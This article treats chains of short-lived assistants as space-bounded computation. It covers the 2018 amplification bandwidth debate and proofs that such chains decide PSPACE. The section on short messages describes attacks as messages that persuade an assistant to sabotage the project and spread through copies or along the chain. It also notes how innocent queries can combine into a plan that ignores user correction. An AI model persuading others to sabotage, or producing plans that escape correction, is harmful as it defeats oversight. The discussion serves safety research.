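# Serial chains of bounded assistants as space-bounded computation

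## The model: assistants, messages and steps

In a serial chain of bounded assistants, many workers take turns on a hard problem. Each works for a short, fixed time, writes a short message for the next worker, and then leaves for good. The workers may be people or language models (AI systems that read and write text). Such chains became a topic in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because some researchers hoped to build very capable systems out of many small pieces of work that people can trust. They also fall under computational complexity theory, the part of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require. Only the message passes from one worker to the next, so a chain is in effect a computer with very little memory and possibly a great many steps.

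### A sheet, a worker and a note

Suppose a sheet of paper on a desk lists fifty wedding guests and every pair who refuse to share a table, along with the question of whether three tables are enough. A worker comes in for ten minutes and finds a note from the previous worker with one complete seating plan. The worker checks the plan against the sheet. If the plan keeps all those pairs apart, the worker writes "yes" and the job is over. Otherwise, the worker writes down the next plan in a fixed order, like an odometer advancing, and leaves. If the plan that failed was the last one, the worker writes "no".

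No worker in this chain knows how the search is going, but the chain is certain to reach the right answer eventually. This will take a long time, because there are 3<sup>50</sup> plans, about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Cleverer workers would leave notes containing a half-finished plan and a remark on which guests are hard to place.

The idea is as old as the theory of computing. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, set out to describe everything that a person calculating by rule could do. To avoid the vague notion of the person's "state of mind", Turing imagined someone who "never does more than one step at a sitting" and who leaves a note of instructions before going away. The note must be sufficient for carrying out one step and writing the next note. Turing's worker also had a paper tape, as long as the calculation needed, which stayed in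 place between sittings. A chain of assistants has no such tape, so the message must contain everything the next assistant is to know about earlier work.

A modern version comes from Ought, a research organisation that studied how to divide thinking among many people. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a worker H who has fifteen minutes and receives the problem x, the number of workers still to come, and the previous worker's partial answer. With three workers, the whole process is H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init"))). The innermost call runs first, so the first worker sees the problem, the number 2, and the word "init" in place of a partial answer. Workers can leave each other any notes they can write and read in the time they have.

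Put generally, a chain follows one rule:

message i = f(input, i, message i−1)

The input is the problem, and n is its length. Message 0 is a fixed blank. Each message has s bits, so there are 2<sup>s</sup> possible messages. The chain has T steps, and message T contains the answer. The function f describes what an assistant does in one turn. It is the same at every step because the assistants are interchangeable. In the plain version of the model, f is deterministic, so the same input, step number and message always lead to the same next message, although real people and language models are less consistent.

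The step budget is the time or amount of text that one assistant may use, and it restricts what f can be. Without it the model would be pointless, because one assistant with unlimited time could do all the work alone. A fixed budget of ten minutes is too small when the problem sheet takes longer than that to read. Theorists therefore usually let the step budget grow moderately with n, and the section on time and memory defines "moderately" precisely.

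### Why anyone would build capability this way

Amplification is Paul Christiano's proposal to build a more capable system from many calls to a weaker assistant that people already trust. People can train an AI system by showing it what to do or by judging what it did. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei observe in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) that this fails when a task is too complicated for a person to judge directly, and they propose to build up the training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones. In the simplest version, described in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), a person answers questions with a model's help, developers train the model to imitate their joint answers, and the person starts again with the improved model. Short pieces of work suit this scheme because developers can collect thousands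 of examples of what a person does in fifteen minutes, and a second person can check any one of them, whereas a year of someone's thinking is hard to collect and harder to check. Most versions arrange the pieces in a tree, in which an assistant passes sub-questions to other assistants and waits for their answers. The chain is the most basic arrangement, and a 2018 dispute over Christiano's proposal was partly about whether its short messages leave room for hard thinking.

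### Machines, time and memory

The usual standard for measuring what a chain could compute is the Turing machine. It has a tape divided into squares, each of which can hold one symbol, and it is always in one of a finite number of internal states. It scans one square at a time. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a fixed table of rules determines what the machine writes, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. Turing justified these restrictions by pointing out that people have limited memory and can take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance. For example, few readers can tell 9999999999999999 from 999999999999999 without counting. A Turing machine can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, and it is slower only by a moderate factor.

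A configuration consists of the contents of the machine's tape, the position of the scanned square and the internal state at one moment. Someone who has the configuration and the table of rules can continue the computation without knowing its history. The message has the same role in a chain of assistants.

Time is the number of steps the machine takes before it stops. Space is the number of squares it uses. Under the convention in *CSE200 Lecture Notes* (Impagliazzo and Gao, 2016), the input is on a separate tape that the machine can read but never change, and only squares on the work tape count as space. The wedding sheet likewise doesn't count, as long as it stays on the desk.

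Complexity theorists sort problems, usually ones with a yes-or-no answer, by how these costs grow as the input length n grows. They call growth polynomial if some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, bounds it. With n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2<sup>n</sup> is about 10<sup>30</sup>. This gap is why theorists treat polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "feasible". P is the class of problems that a machine can solve in a polynomial number of steps, and PSPACE is the class that it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorists' moderate step budget is polynomial time in n.

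Every problem in P is also in PSPACE, because a machine that takes a million steps cannot visit more than about a million squares. The reverse is doubtful, because a machine can reuse a square but not a step. The University of Waterloo's *Space Complexity* illustrates this with SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. The machine tries one choice, erases its working and tries the next. With fifty variables it may try 2<sup>50</sup> choices, roughly a quadrillion, but it never needs more memory than it takes to check one. The wedding chain works the same way. Two bits are enough to name each guest's table, so a plan fits in 100 bits, and the chain can reuse the same 100 bits for every one of those 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> plans.

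A recent theorem shows how far memory reuse can go. In 2024 the computer scientist Ryan Williams found a way to redo any computation of t steps with memory of only about √(t log t). For a trillion steps, that is a few million squares, ignoring constant factors. According to Quanta Magazine's *For Algorithms, a Little Memory Outweighs a Lot of Time* (2025), the result surprised Williams so much that he at first assumed his proof contained an error. Blog@CACM's *You Need Much Less Memory than Time* calls the best earlier simulation, from 1977, far weaker. However, the redone computation can take enormously longer than the original.

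Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is strictly larger than P, but nobody has proved it. The University of Waterloo lists the question as open, along with the better-known question of whether P equals NP, the class of problems whose solutions a machine can check in polynomial time. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, Anthropic's AI model Claude produced a computer-checked proof in 2026 of an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P and NP differ, but P versus NP remains unsolved.

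### Four choices

The rule for message i leaves four things open, and theorems about chains come out very differently depending on how one settles them.

How much the messages must hold depends on whether the input is re-readable. If the wedding sheet stays on the desk, every worker can consult it and the note need only hold a plan. If the first worker takes the sheet home, the notes must also record who refuses to sit with whom. Fifty guests form 1,225 pairs, and in general each pair takes one bit, so the notes would have to carry up to 1,225 bits in addition to the plan. There are cases in between, such as when each worker sees one page of a long document. Even a re-readable input can be too long for one assistant to read in full, and then the message must also tell the next assistant where to look. Ought gives the example of sorting a list of a million items, which no worker could receive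 whole, and proposes giving workers pointers, which are short labels they can open when they need the data.

The clock is the step number i, which each assistant may or may not get along with the message. In Ought's formula, the number of workers still to come serves as the clock. Complexity theorists have studied almost the same model. *Branching-time model checking of one-counter processes* (2009) defines a "serializable" computation as one that runs in many stages, each of which gets the original input, its own index and a constant number of bits from the stage before. *A Generalized Quantifier Concept in Computational Complexity Theory* calls the corresponding devices bottleneck machines. Assistants without a clock can keep count in the message, but this takes 20 bits for a million steps and 40 for a trillion. A page of text has ample room for that but a three-bit message doesn't, so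 a separate clock helps most in chains with the shortest messages.

The message length s can stay constant or grow with n. If s is constant, the note is no longer for a thousand guests than for ten. If s grows like the logarithm of n, the message has room for a few positions in the input, since 20 bits can single out any one of a million characters. Rao (2018), in *Lecture 10*, treats this as the smallest sensible amount of memory for a Turing machine, because keeping track of a place in the input takes that much. A message of polynomial length can hold a complete candidate solution and working notes. With messages of that length, and as many steps as they need, chains of polynomial-time assistants decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. These statements are about growth, but a real note has a maximum length and a real problem has a definite size, so applying the theorems to an actual chain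 takes some judgement about which kind of growth is the fair comparison.

If each assistant works for polynomial time and the number of assistants, T, is also polynomial, the total work is polynomial and a single machine could do all of it in one run. Such a chain can't solve any problem outside P, however long its messages are. To solve problems outside P, T has to grow faster than any polynomial, and theorems about PSPACE generally allow it to be exponential. The wedding chain shows how long this can take in practice. At ten minutes a plan, the full search takes about 10<sup>19</sup> years, roughly a billion times the age of the universe.

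### When a chain must repeat itself

In a chain without a clock, message length limits the number of useful steps. Without the step number, the rule is message i = f(input, message i−1). The input never changes, so each message fully determines the next. There are 2<sup>s</sup> + 1 messages from message 0 to message 2<sup>s</sup>, but only 2<sup>s</sup> different messages exist, so at least two must be the same. If message 9 equals message 4, for example, then message 10 equals message 5, message 11 equals message 6, and the chain repeats the same five messages for ever. A deterministic chain without a clock therefore repeats a message after at most 2<sup>s</sup> steps, and if it has not produced its answer by then, it never will.

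With s = 3 there are eight messages, from 000 to 111. One possible chain runs 000, 101, 011, 110, 101. It returns to 101 at step 4 and then keeps cycling through 011, 110 and 101, so the other four messages never appear. The longest chain without a repeat goes through all eight messages, for instance by counting in binary from 000 to 111 in seven steps. The assistant at step 8 can only repeat an earlier assistant's message or the blank one from the start. Lecture slides from the University of Washington use the same kind of counter to show that a problem described by n bits can require 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 steps, so the upper bound on the number of steps cannot be lowered in general.

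Rao proves the corresponding fact for Turing machines. The number of configurations is the number of possible contents of the work tape, times the number of possible positions on the two tapes, times the number of lines in the program. For a machine with s squares of memory, where s is at least about log n, this is at most 2^(cs) for some constant c. A machine that runs for more steps than that has repeated a configuration, so it never halts.

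The ceiling rises quickly with s. When s = 40, which is five typed characters in the usual encoding, there are 1,099,511,627,776 possible messages. A processor taking a billion steps a second could go through them all in about eighteen minutes, while a chain of workers with ten minutes each would need some 21 million years. A thousand-character note has about 8,000 bits, so the number of possible notes has more than 2,400 digits, and no chain of people or language models writing ordinary notes will ever use them all.

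The argument fails if the assistants have a clock. An assistant who finds 101 at step 4 may then act differently from one who finds 101 at step 900, so the chain need not loop even when a message repeats. The argument also fails if the assistants act partly at random, as people do and as language models usually do, because the chain can then leave a loop by chance. Randomness does not make the message any longer, though, so an assistant who receives 101 for the tenth time still cannot know about the previous nine.

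## The argument over bandwidth in Christiano's amplification proposal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an alignment researcher, set out his doubts about amplification in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, also published the text, with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs. Christiano also took part in the long reader discussion that followed. Much of the exchange concerns how to train AI systems to imitate people, but the disagreement relevant to chains is about whether people who work briefly and pass on little can do hard thinking together. The bandwidth objection is the claim that they can't, however long the chain, because short messages cannot carry the information that hard thinking needs.

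### One-day agents and Hessian-free optimization

Christiano challenged Yudkowsky to name a task that a system built by amplification could never do. Yudkowsky answered with a thought experiment in which copies of a bright agent who knows only concrete arithmetic run in sequence. Each copy exists for one day, long enough to learn algebra, and then stops. He asked how such copies could ever invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that accounts for changes in the slope of the error without writing out the Hessian, the enormous table of second derivatives that describes those changes.

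Yudkowsky admitted that Hessian-free optimization had already gone out of use, but it suited the argument because it has no simple human metaphor. A person can partly understand a second derivative by thinking of acceleration. Yudkowsky knew of no comparable picture that would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimization in an engineering design, and thought such a person would be very unlikely to invent one. If calculus takes more than a day to learn, every agent in the sequence stops before learning it. Good notes from earlier agents don't help, because no agent has enough time to learn to understand them.

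Yudkowsky saw one way around this, but considered it useless for safety. The agents could follow rules for operating a Turing machine that ran a generally intelligent program. The program might well invent the method, but the agents would understand the invention no better than an immortal dog trained to work the machine. Yudkowsky compared them to the person in the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, who knows no Chinese but produces Chinese replies by following written rules. That person cannot express their own taste in food when the replies are restaurant orders, and Yudkowsky argued that the agents' good intentions would likewise have no influence on the output.

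Yudkowsky inferred the one-day limit from the scheme's need for many examples of people at work. He thought a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things, but he was not sure that people with an IQ of 90 who each live for one day would discover fire or invent the wheel.

The two also disagreed about how much repeated amplification can improve a system. Christiano had offered the Go program AlphaGo as a model for amplification. AlphaGo searches ahead for good moves, learns to predict what the search will find, and then searches again with the better predictions. Yudkowsky replied that the rules of Go provide an outside measure of success. He imagined a network whose play improves somewhat the longer it runs, but only up to a point. A second network could learn to predict the first network's state after 100 rounds, and the process could continue from there. This saves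 time, but the play never gets better than the first network could reach by running longer. Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected even people with only a short time each to converge on good enough answers eventually. Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect this of one-day agents.

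### Weeks, minutes and human transistors

In the comment thread, one sceptical reader chose a different test case, working out how to upload a human mind and run it at 10,000 times normal speed. The reader thought this would take at least the equivalent of a year of general reasoning by a competent scientist. Christiano asked whether the reader really believed that 100,000 scientists thinking for a week each, one after another, could not match one scientist thinking for a year. The 100,000 weeks add up to about 1,900 years, which allows for a great deal of waste, so he was asking whether short turns lose something that extra labour cannot replace.

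Christiano could imagine such a loss for problems that need unusual creativity, or complex concepts that a person must handle intuitively, but he did not see it for mind uploading. Mind uploading has several possible approaches, and each has to meet many constraints. To check them, scientists must build models, compare rival hypotheses and examine many observations. Different people can do different parts of this work, though with some loss of efficiency.

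The reader accepted all of this and said it would be surprising if the week-long scientists failed, but had doubts about shorter turns. Ten million scientists with ten minutes each have about 190 years of working time, yet the reader did not think they could match one scientist with a week unless they became "human transistors". A human transistor is a person who carries out a step of an algorithm without understanding what the whole algorithm computes.

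The reader's reason was that catching up takes time. A story on the blog Slate Star Codex describes alchemists whose thinking is limited by their lifespans, although each generation distils what it has learned for the next. The reader guessed that scientists with a week might need a day or two to absorb what others had found, and could spend the rest on new work. Scientists with thirty minutes would have too little time to take in decades of earlier results. The knowledge would then have to be spread across many people without any of them holding it, as an ant colony can do things that no ant has in mind. The reader had not thought hard about where the change comes between a week and ten minutes. It must depend partly on how well earlier scientists write, because a good summary can save a successor days of reading. A later section turns this trade-off into a simple model.

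Christiano answered that people would have to divide the knowledge as well as the work. For example, a theory might say that reality is the one thing that satisfies both constraints A and B. One person could then be responsible for A and another for B, and a third could refer to the theory without holding either constraint in mind. He asked the reader what a person can do with knowledge in one head that a group could not do with the same knowledge spread among its members.

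### Wide state

Another commenter thought that some work leaves too much to hand over. As an example of work that is easy to hand over, the commenter gave the simplex algorithm, a standard method for finding the best plan under a set of linear constraints. Each step depends only on a single table of numbers, so anyone can take the table, carry out one step and pass on the result. Many other searches have what the commenter called "wide" state, where the searcher has to keep in mind the current position, earlier positions and past judgements about where to look. The commenter expected creative science and engineering to be like this. Each scientist could then spend the whole week digesting what had happened so far and vanish before adding anything.

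The commenter illustrated the problem with a game-playing program. To choose a move, the program searches a tree of its own options, the opponent's replies to each, and so on. If the branches are unrelated, separate workers can each examine one and send back only a score. But a trap discovered in one branch may be worth looking for in the others, and a worker who sends back only a score cannot warn the workers on neighbouring branches.

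Christiano replied that a worker who needs something from another branch can have that entire branch worked out again. This takes more labour but needs no direct link between the branches. More generally, he proposed distributing the state over many agents, and said it was an open question whether this works. He was more confident about formal knowledge. He thought that people can split up and pass on anything they can formalise, and that intuition lets them reach quickly what formal steps would reach slowly. He gave the same answer to Yudkowsky's example of calculus. It is a good answer for textbook calculus, where the definitions and rules are already written down, but it is less convincing for the earlier stage, when someone has a promising idea and cannot yet say exactly what it is.

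Distributing the state is also harder in a chain than in a tree. A worker in a tree who is waiting for an answer still remembers why they asked, but in a chain all the earlier assistants have gone, so the next one either finds the state in the message or works it out again from the input. A long message could serve as a kind of tape, with each assistant reading and changing one small part and copying the rest without studying it. Nobody would then need a week to digest the whole message, but each assistant's work would be almost as simple as a transistor's.

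### Wei Dai's argument

Some skills may be impossible to divide. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano credits Wei Dai, another participant in these debates, with the example of translation. A person who has seen many English phrases with their French equivalents can translate new ones, but may be unable to explain how. The only way to use the skill is to give that person a sentence. If each assistant sees only a word or two, nobody reads a whole sentence, so the skill goes unused no matter how many assistants there are.

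In the comment thread, Christiano called this a tight impossibility argument and saw that it might extend to science, where training may help only when a scientist has an entire hypothesis in mind. He still proposed to keep dividing tasks and accept the loss. Translations would get worse, and after enough rounds of amplification the system might know no French and be able only to suggest using a dictionary. The original person has in effect become an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common queries.

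Christiano asks whether enough copies of this overseer could still form arbitrarily smart groups, a property he calls universality. The groups would lack many facts and skills that individual people have, but they could relearn French from books, examples or human translators, and store what they learned outside any one person's memory. This answers Dai only if people without their trained skills can still work out how to acquire them, which Christiano presents as an open question.

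Whether short messages limit a chain depends largely on how much each assistant may read. If the French sentence is part of an input that assistants can reread, and it fits within the step budget, even a very short message is no obstacle, because one assistant can read and translate the whole sentence. Dai's argument applies when the text that must be considered together is too large for any single turn. This might be true of a novel, if the right translation of a remark in the last chapter depends on how a character spoke throughout the book.

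### Why Christiano wanted short messages

Dai's example uses low-bandwidth oversight, in which everything an assistant reads, including the task and other people's answers, comes from a limited set of short texts. In the comment thread, Christiano describes people who each get less than 100 bits of input, about as much information as twenty random letters. Under high-bandwidth oversight, an assistant can read as much as it has time for within a limit such as fifteen minutes or a day. Yudkowsky's one-day agents and the week-long scientists are high-bandwidth examples.

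Christiano proposed such tight limits for security, even though they make every task harder. He defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes an assistant stop behaving cooperatively. For example, a clever argument might persuade someone to sabotage the project. Adding people protects well against rare, random lapses, because several people are unlikely to have one at the same time. But if they are all copies of the same person, an argument that persuades one of them will persuade every other copy that reads it. In a chain, the first assistant to be persuaded could also repeat the argument in its message to the next.

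Christiano's remedy is to divide tasks until every piece is simpler than the simplest attack. He defines the complexity of a query Q as

k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

where μ(Q) is the probability that a well-meaning person, choosing queries at random by whatever methods they can think of, would come up with Q. With logarithms to base 2, a query that turns up once in a million tries has a complexity of about 20 bits.

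A piece of a query can be simpler than the whole because the same piece may come from many different queries. "When did this happen?" could arise while someone is deciding whether an event caused the Great Depression, or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. Christiano supposes that half of random queries arise as parts of other random queries, and that each larger query has N parts. The probability of a part is then at least the combined probability of the larger queries that contain it, divided by 2N. So the part is at least as probable as the query it came from, and in this sense no more complex, if that query contributes at most 1/(2N) of the combined probability. When N is 16, this fraction is 1/32, or 2<sup>−5</sup>, so the part must leave out about five bits of information about the original query. Christiano was sure this was not the right definition of complexity and expected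 that researchers could find a better one.

He also estimated that someone who tries one query every thirty seconds for a working year could test about 200,000, and that ten people could test two million. Christiano suspected that people looking for attacks deliberately would find them at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as by random sampling, so he thought it would be easy to check whether 100 million random queries contain an attack. He felt fairly safe relying on 10<sup>8</sup> queries to contain none and fairly unsafe with 10<sup>30</sup>, and did not know where in between the attacks would begin. It takes about 27 bits to pick out one of 10<sup>8</sup> queries and about 100 bits to pick out one of 10<sup>30</sup>, which is between six and twenty-two lower-case letters. These numbers are guesses about careful people who know the risks, and are not based on experiments.

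With so few possible queries, a table recording a person's response to each one could replace the person. Christiano accepts this, and writes that if the impoverished overseer is universal, using such a table enough times can produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour. Some Turing machines with quite small tables of rules can run any program if the tape is long enough, but it is much less clear whether a table of ordinary human responses has that power. Low-bandwidth oversight therefore makes the assistants easier to protect, but also makes them very similar to human transistors.

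Short messages alone don't give a chain the protection of low bandwidth. If every assistant can re-read a ten-page problem, anyone who can plant an argument in those pages can expose every assistant to it, even if each passes only three bits to the next.

### Three claims in one objection

People who raise the bandwidth objection may mean that a chain cannot compute the answer at all, that it would take impractically long, or that it would compute the answer without any assistant understanding it. Participants in the 2018 exchange often moved between these meanings. Yudkowsky's doubt about fire and the wheel concerns what the agents could achieve, while his remark about the dog concerns what they would understand. The example of the scientist who spends all week digesting could illustrate either slow progress or none.

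Mathematicians can settle whether a chain can compute an answer once the message length, the step budget and what the assistants can re-read are fixed. Their proofs treat an assistant as any rule that fits within the step budget, so a proof that no such rule works would apply to people and language models with the same limits. A proof that some rule works would show only that a chain could produce Hessian-free optimization if every assistant followed suitable instructions. Assistants who know only arithmetic might never think of those instructions. Yudkowsky in effect grants that the instructions exist when he allows his agents to operate a Turing machine, but he doubts that the agents could arrive at Hessian-free optimization through their own understanding.

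For some problems, mathematicians can settle part of the claim about time by proving that short messages force a chain to take at least a certain number of steps. Whether that number is practical depends on how long each step takes and how long anyone is willing to wait. Christiano doesn't mind an enormous process because nobody would run all of it. A trained model would stand in for most of the assistants, so each round of training would involve only a few of them at a time. The finished AI system does have to be fast, and he considers even a tenfold slowdown almost certainly fatal. His reply depends on a model's ability to learn what a very large group would conclude. Anyone who actually runs the whole chain, whether of people or language models, has to wait for every step.

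No theorem about computing power can settle whether the assistants understand the result. A chain whose members all understand the plan could write the same messages as a chain whose members just follow rules, and a proof about one would hold for the other. The difference matters for safety. Yudkowsky argues that good people operating the parts of a machine don't make the machine good. Even if they are allowed to break the rules when they see fit, they can't tell whether a given step serves a good or bad purpose.

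Christiano agreed that well-meaning people can together carry out a harmful search for the best option. In *Universality and security amplification* he gives an example in which someone asks what the user wants, receives a description of the user's values, and then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Each question looks innocent, but together they produce a plan that follows the description without regard for whether the user can correct it. His argument for safety therefore never assumed that a system is safe because its parts are. He wanted to begin with weak agents that do no harmful optimization and to combine them without introducing any. The people involved would have to recognise which combinations are dangerous, and he regarded this as an important unsolved theoretical problem.

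One reader in the comment thread pointed to ordinary companies as a hopeful case. Companies produce things that no employee could produce alone, and the reader thought they go only moderately wrong because the executives have a fair idea of the whole picture. A chain of assistants has no executives, and the nearest substitute is to state the overall plan in every message, which uses up part of the message and part of each assistant's time.

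Christiano hoped experiments would settle the dispute. In the same thread, he wrote that people with moderate training and experience could probably learn to break a task like designing Hessian-free optimization into tiny pieces without acting as human transistors. He expected good demonstrations within about one to two years. Two years later, a reader asked whether they had appeared, and he said they had not. He reported reasonable progress on physics questions, which he considered easier than his original example, but it was much slower than he had hoped. He said he had changed his mind mostly about people, institutions and getting things done, and that others should draw their own conclusions from the delay.

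## Proofs: chains with polynomial-length messages decide exactly PSPACE

Suppose that every assistant in a chain can re-read the input and works for polynomial time, that messages are at most polynomially long, and that the number of steps, T, is at most 2<sup>q(n)</sup> for some polynomial q. Such chains solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are those a single machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For this natural setting, the result settles the strictest form of the bandwidth objection, which is that a chain of short-lived assistants cannot solve some hard problems at all. The proof first shows that a machine can simulate a chain, then proves the converse.

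### A machine in place of the chain

A single machine can simulate any chain of this sort. It starts with message 0 on its work tape. It carries out the first assistant's turn on a blank stretch of tape, reading the input as that assistant would, to obtain message 1. Then it erases message 0 and its scratch work, keeps message 1, and does the same for the second assistant. After T rounds, the tape holds the answer.

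At any moment, the machine needs room for the current message, one assistant's working and the current position in the chain. An assistant who works for n³ steps cannot fill more than about n³ squares, and a position of up to 2<sup>q(n)</sup> takes about q(n) bits. All three amounts are polynomial in n, so their sum is too. The machine reuses the same working space for each assistant, so the length of the chain affects the memory only through the bits needed to store the position.

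### A chain in place of the machine

Conversely, a chain can solve any problem in PSPACE by simulating a machine that solves it with polynomial memory. Each message is the machine's configuration. Each assistant looks up the input symbol the machine is scanning, finds the matching rule in the machine's table, makes the one change it calls for and copies everything else. When the machine stops, the current assistant writes down the machine's answer, and any later assistants copy it.

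These messages can be short. For example, a machine might have ten internal states, an input of a million characters and a work tape of 1,000 squares, each holding one of four symbols. The tape contents take 2,000 bits, the position on the work tape 10, the position in the input 20 and the state 4, so the whole configuration fits in 2,034 bits, or about 250 typed characters. A machine that halts never repeats a configuration, so it stops within exponentially many steps, and a chain of exponential length is long enough to follow it.

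The proof does not require each assistant to make only one change. If each makes a thousand, the chain becomes a thousand times shorter. A polynomial step budget can shorten the chain only by a polynomial factor, so an exponentially long chain remains exponentially long.

This deals with part of the worry about "wide" state in the 2018 discussion. A searcher who keeps many earlier positions and judgements in mind can be interrupted at any moment without loss, provided that all of it can be written down and fits in the message. But the successors in this proof only change one symbol and copy the rest, without understanding what they receive.

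### A formula with forty variables

A less mechanical example is the standard hard problem for PSPACE, a relative of the SAT problem from the first section. The problem is to decide whether a quantified Boolean formula is true. This is a logical formula with either ∃ ("there is a value of") or ∀ ("for every value of") in front of each variable. *Computational Complexity*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Illinois, gives two examples. The statement ∀y ∃x (x = y) is true because x can match any value of y, while ∃x ∀y (x = y) is false because no single value of x equals both values of y.

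The slides also present such a formula as a game. One player sets the ∃ variables and tries to make the formula true, the other sets the ∀ variables and tries to make it false, and they move in the order the variables appear. The quantified statement is true exactly when the ∃ player has a winning strategy. Many questions about planning against an opponent have this form, and no short certificate is known for them in general, since a winning strategy must include a reply to every possible move.

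A chain can evaluate the formula by depth-first search, which follows one line of play to its end before it backs up to try the next. Each complete setting of the variables is a leaf of the search tree, and each assistant checks one leaf. For every variable, the message contains its current value and, if that value is 1, the result that came out when the variable was 0. Here is the whole chain for ∀y ∃x (x = y), with 1 for true and 0 for false:

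| Assistant | Setting checked | Is x = y? | Message to the next assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y = 0, x = 0 | yes | y is 0; x is 1, and x = 0 gave true |
| 2 | y = 0, x = 1 | no | y is 1, and y = 0 gave true; x is 0 |
| 3 | y = 1, x = 0 | no | y is 1, and y = 0 gave true; x is 1, and x = 0 gave false |
| 4 | y = 1, x = 1 | yes | the statement is true |

The second assistant has now seen both values of x. Since x has an ∃, one success is enough, so the assistant records "true" for y = 0, erases the notes on x and moves on to y = 1. The fourth assistant finds that y = 1 also gives "true". Since y has a ∀, the formula requires both results to be true, and they are.

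The message has two bits per variable, so 40 variables need about 80 bits. About 40 bits would be enough if the assistants skipped unnecessary checks. If x = 0 gives "true" for an ∃ variable, there is no need to try x = 1, so an assistant who finds x set to 1 can infer that x = 0 gave "false". The same works for ∀ with true and false exchanged.

Plain search must check 2<sup>40</sup> leaves, about 1.1 trillion, which would take about two million years at a minute each. A computer that checks a billion leaves a second would finish in minutes. With 80 variables the message grows to only 160 bits, but the same computer would need about 38 million years.

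These figures are for plain search, and better methods may exist. For formulas with only ∃ in front, theorists had long conjectured that every algorithm needs at least 2<sup>cn</sup> time for some fixed c > 0, even when the formula is a list of conditions with three variables each. In October 2026 OpenAI proved this conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, false. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on *Computational Complexity*, the blog of complexity theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives the new running time as roughly 2 to the power n log log n / √(log n), up to a constant factor in the exponent. That is still far more than polynomial, and the improvement appears only as n grows, so it is unlikely to help much with 40 variables. The result also doesn't cover formulas that mix ∃ and ∀.

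Quantified formulas matter here because every problem in PSPACE can take this form. The Illinois slides explain how. Let R<sub>i</sub>(C, D) mean that a machine can get from configuration C to configuration D within 2<sup>i</sup> steps. It can do so within twice as many steps if there is some halfway configuration M that it can reach from C, and from which it can reach D:

R<sub>i+1</sub>(C, D) = ∃M [R<sub>i</sub>(C, M) and R<sub>i</sub>(M, D)]

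This formula contains two copies of R<sub>i</sub>, so it doubles in size at every level and soon becomes exponentially long. The remedy is to use ∀ to make one copy do both jobs:

R<sub>i+1</sub>(C, D) = ∃M ∀(A, B) [if (A, B) is (C, M) or (M, D), then R<sub>i</sub>(A, B)]

Each level now adds only about as many symbols as a configuration has bits. A machine with S bits of memory runs for at most about 2<sup>S</sup> steps, so about S levels are enough and the whole formula has length of order S². A chain that can evaluate quantified formulas can therefore solve any problem in PSPACE after a polynomial-time translation.

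### Short chains, short messages and chance

Polynomially many assistants who each work for polynomial time can decide only problems in P. For example, n² assistants taking n³ steps each take n⁵ steps in total. Conversely, one assistant with a large enough polynomial budget can solve any given problem in P. Chains of polynomial length therefore decide exactly P, and longer messages don't change this. All the extra power in the PSPACE theorem comes from letting T grow faster than any polynomial.

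A chain of intermediate length T has the power of a machine limited simultaneously to polynomial memory and about T times a polynomial number of steps. For chains that anyone might run, this description is more useful than the PSPACE theorem, because a million assistants can do at most a million turns' worth of work.

Without a clock, a deterministic chain with very short messages stays inside P. If messages have c log₂ n bits, there are only n<sup>c</sup> possible messages. For n = 1,000 and c = 2, that is about 20 bits and a million possible messages. The chain must start repeating itself within n<sup>c</sup> steps, so it does only a polynomial amount of useful work. With a clock, five possible messages are enough for all of PSPACE, as the next section shows.

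The space hierarchy theorem shows that machines with sufficiently more memory can solve more problems. Suppose that g(n) grows faster than f(n), meaning that f(n)/g(n) tends to zero, and that a machine can compute g(n) using at most g(n) memory. Then some problem can be solved with memory of order g(n) but not with memory of order f(n).

The proof builds a machine, D, whose input is a description of another machine followed by padding of any length. D runs the described machine on this same input within memory g(n), counting the steps so that it can stop if the machine loops, and then gives the opposite answer. No machine with memory f(n) can solve the same problem as D, because on a long enough input D would have enough room to run that machine and would then give a different answer from it.

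For chains, the theorem implies that longer messages give strictly more power when assistants have no time limit and no more scratch paper than the message itself. For example, chains with n²-bit messages can then solve some problem that chains with n-bit messages cannot. Nobody has proved that longer messages help if every assistant may use any polynomial amount of scratch paper. P might equal PSPACE, in which case one assistant could solve the whole problem without a message.

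Chance adds nothing at this level. Suppose that assistants may toss coins, and that the chain must reach the right answer with a probability of at least two thirds. A machine without coins can still imitate it with polynomial memory:

1. To find the chance that one message leads to another in a single step, the machine tries every sequence of coin tosses that the assistant could make and counts how many lead there.
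2. For two steps, it goes through every possible message in the middle. It multiplies the chance of reaching that message by the chance of going on from it to the last one, and adds up the results.
3. For four steps, it does the same with the two-step chances, and it continues doubling until it has covered the whole chain.

Even an exponentially long chain needs only polynomially many doublings. At each level, the machine stores a few messages and a running total. It can round the totals to polynomially many digits and still distinguish a probability of two thirds from one third.

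OpenAI proved in 2026 that machines with only logarithmic memory also don't need randomness. Fortnow lists the result in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). According to Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), the company later released a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Limiting a machine's entire working memory to logarithmic size is stricter than limiting assistants to short messages while giving them plenty of scratch paper.

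### Rating alignment proposals by complexity class

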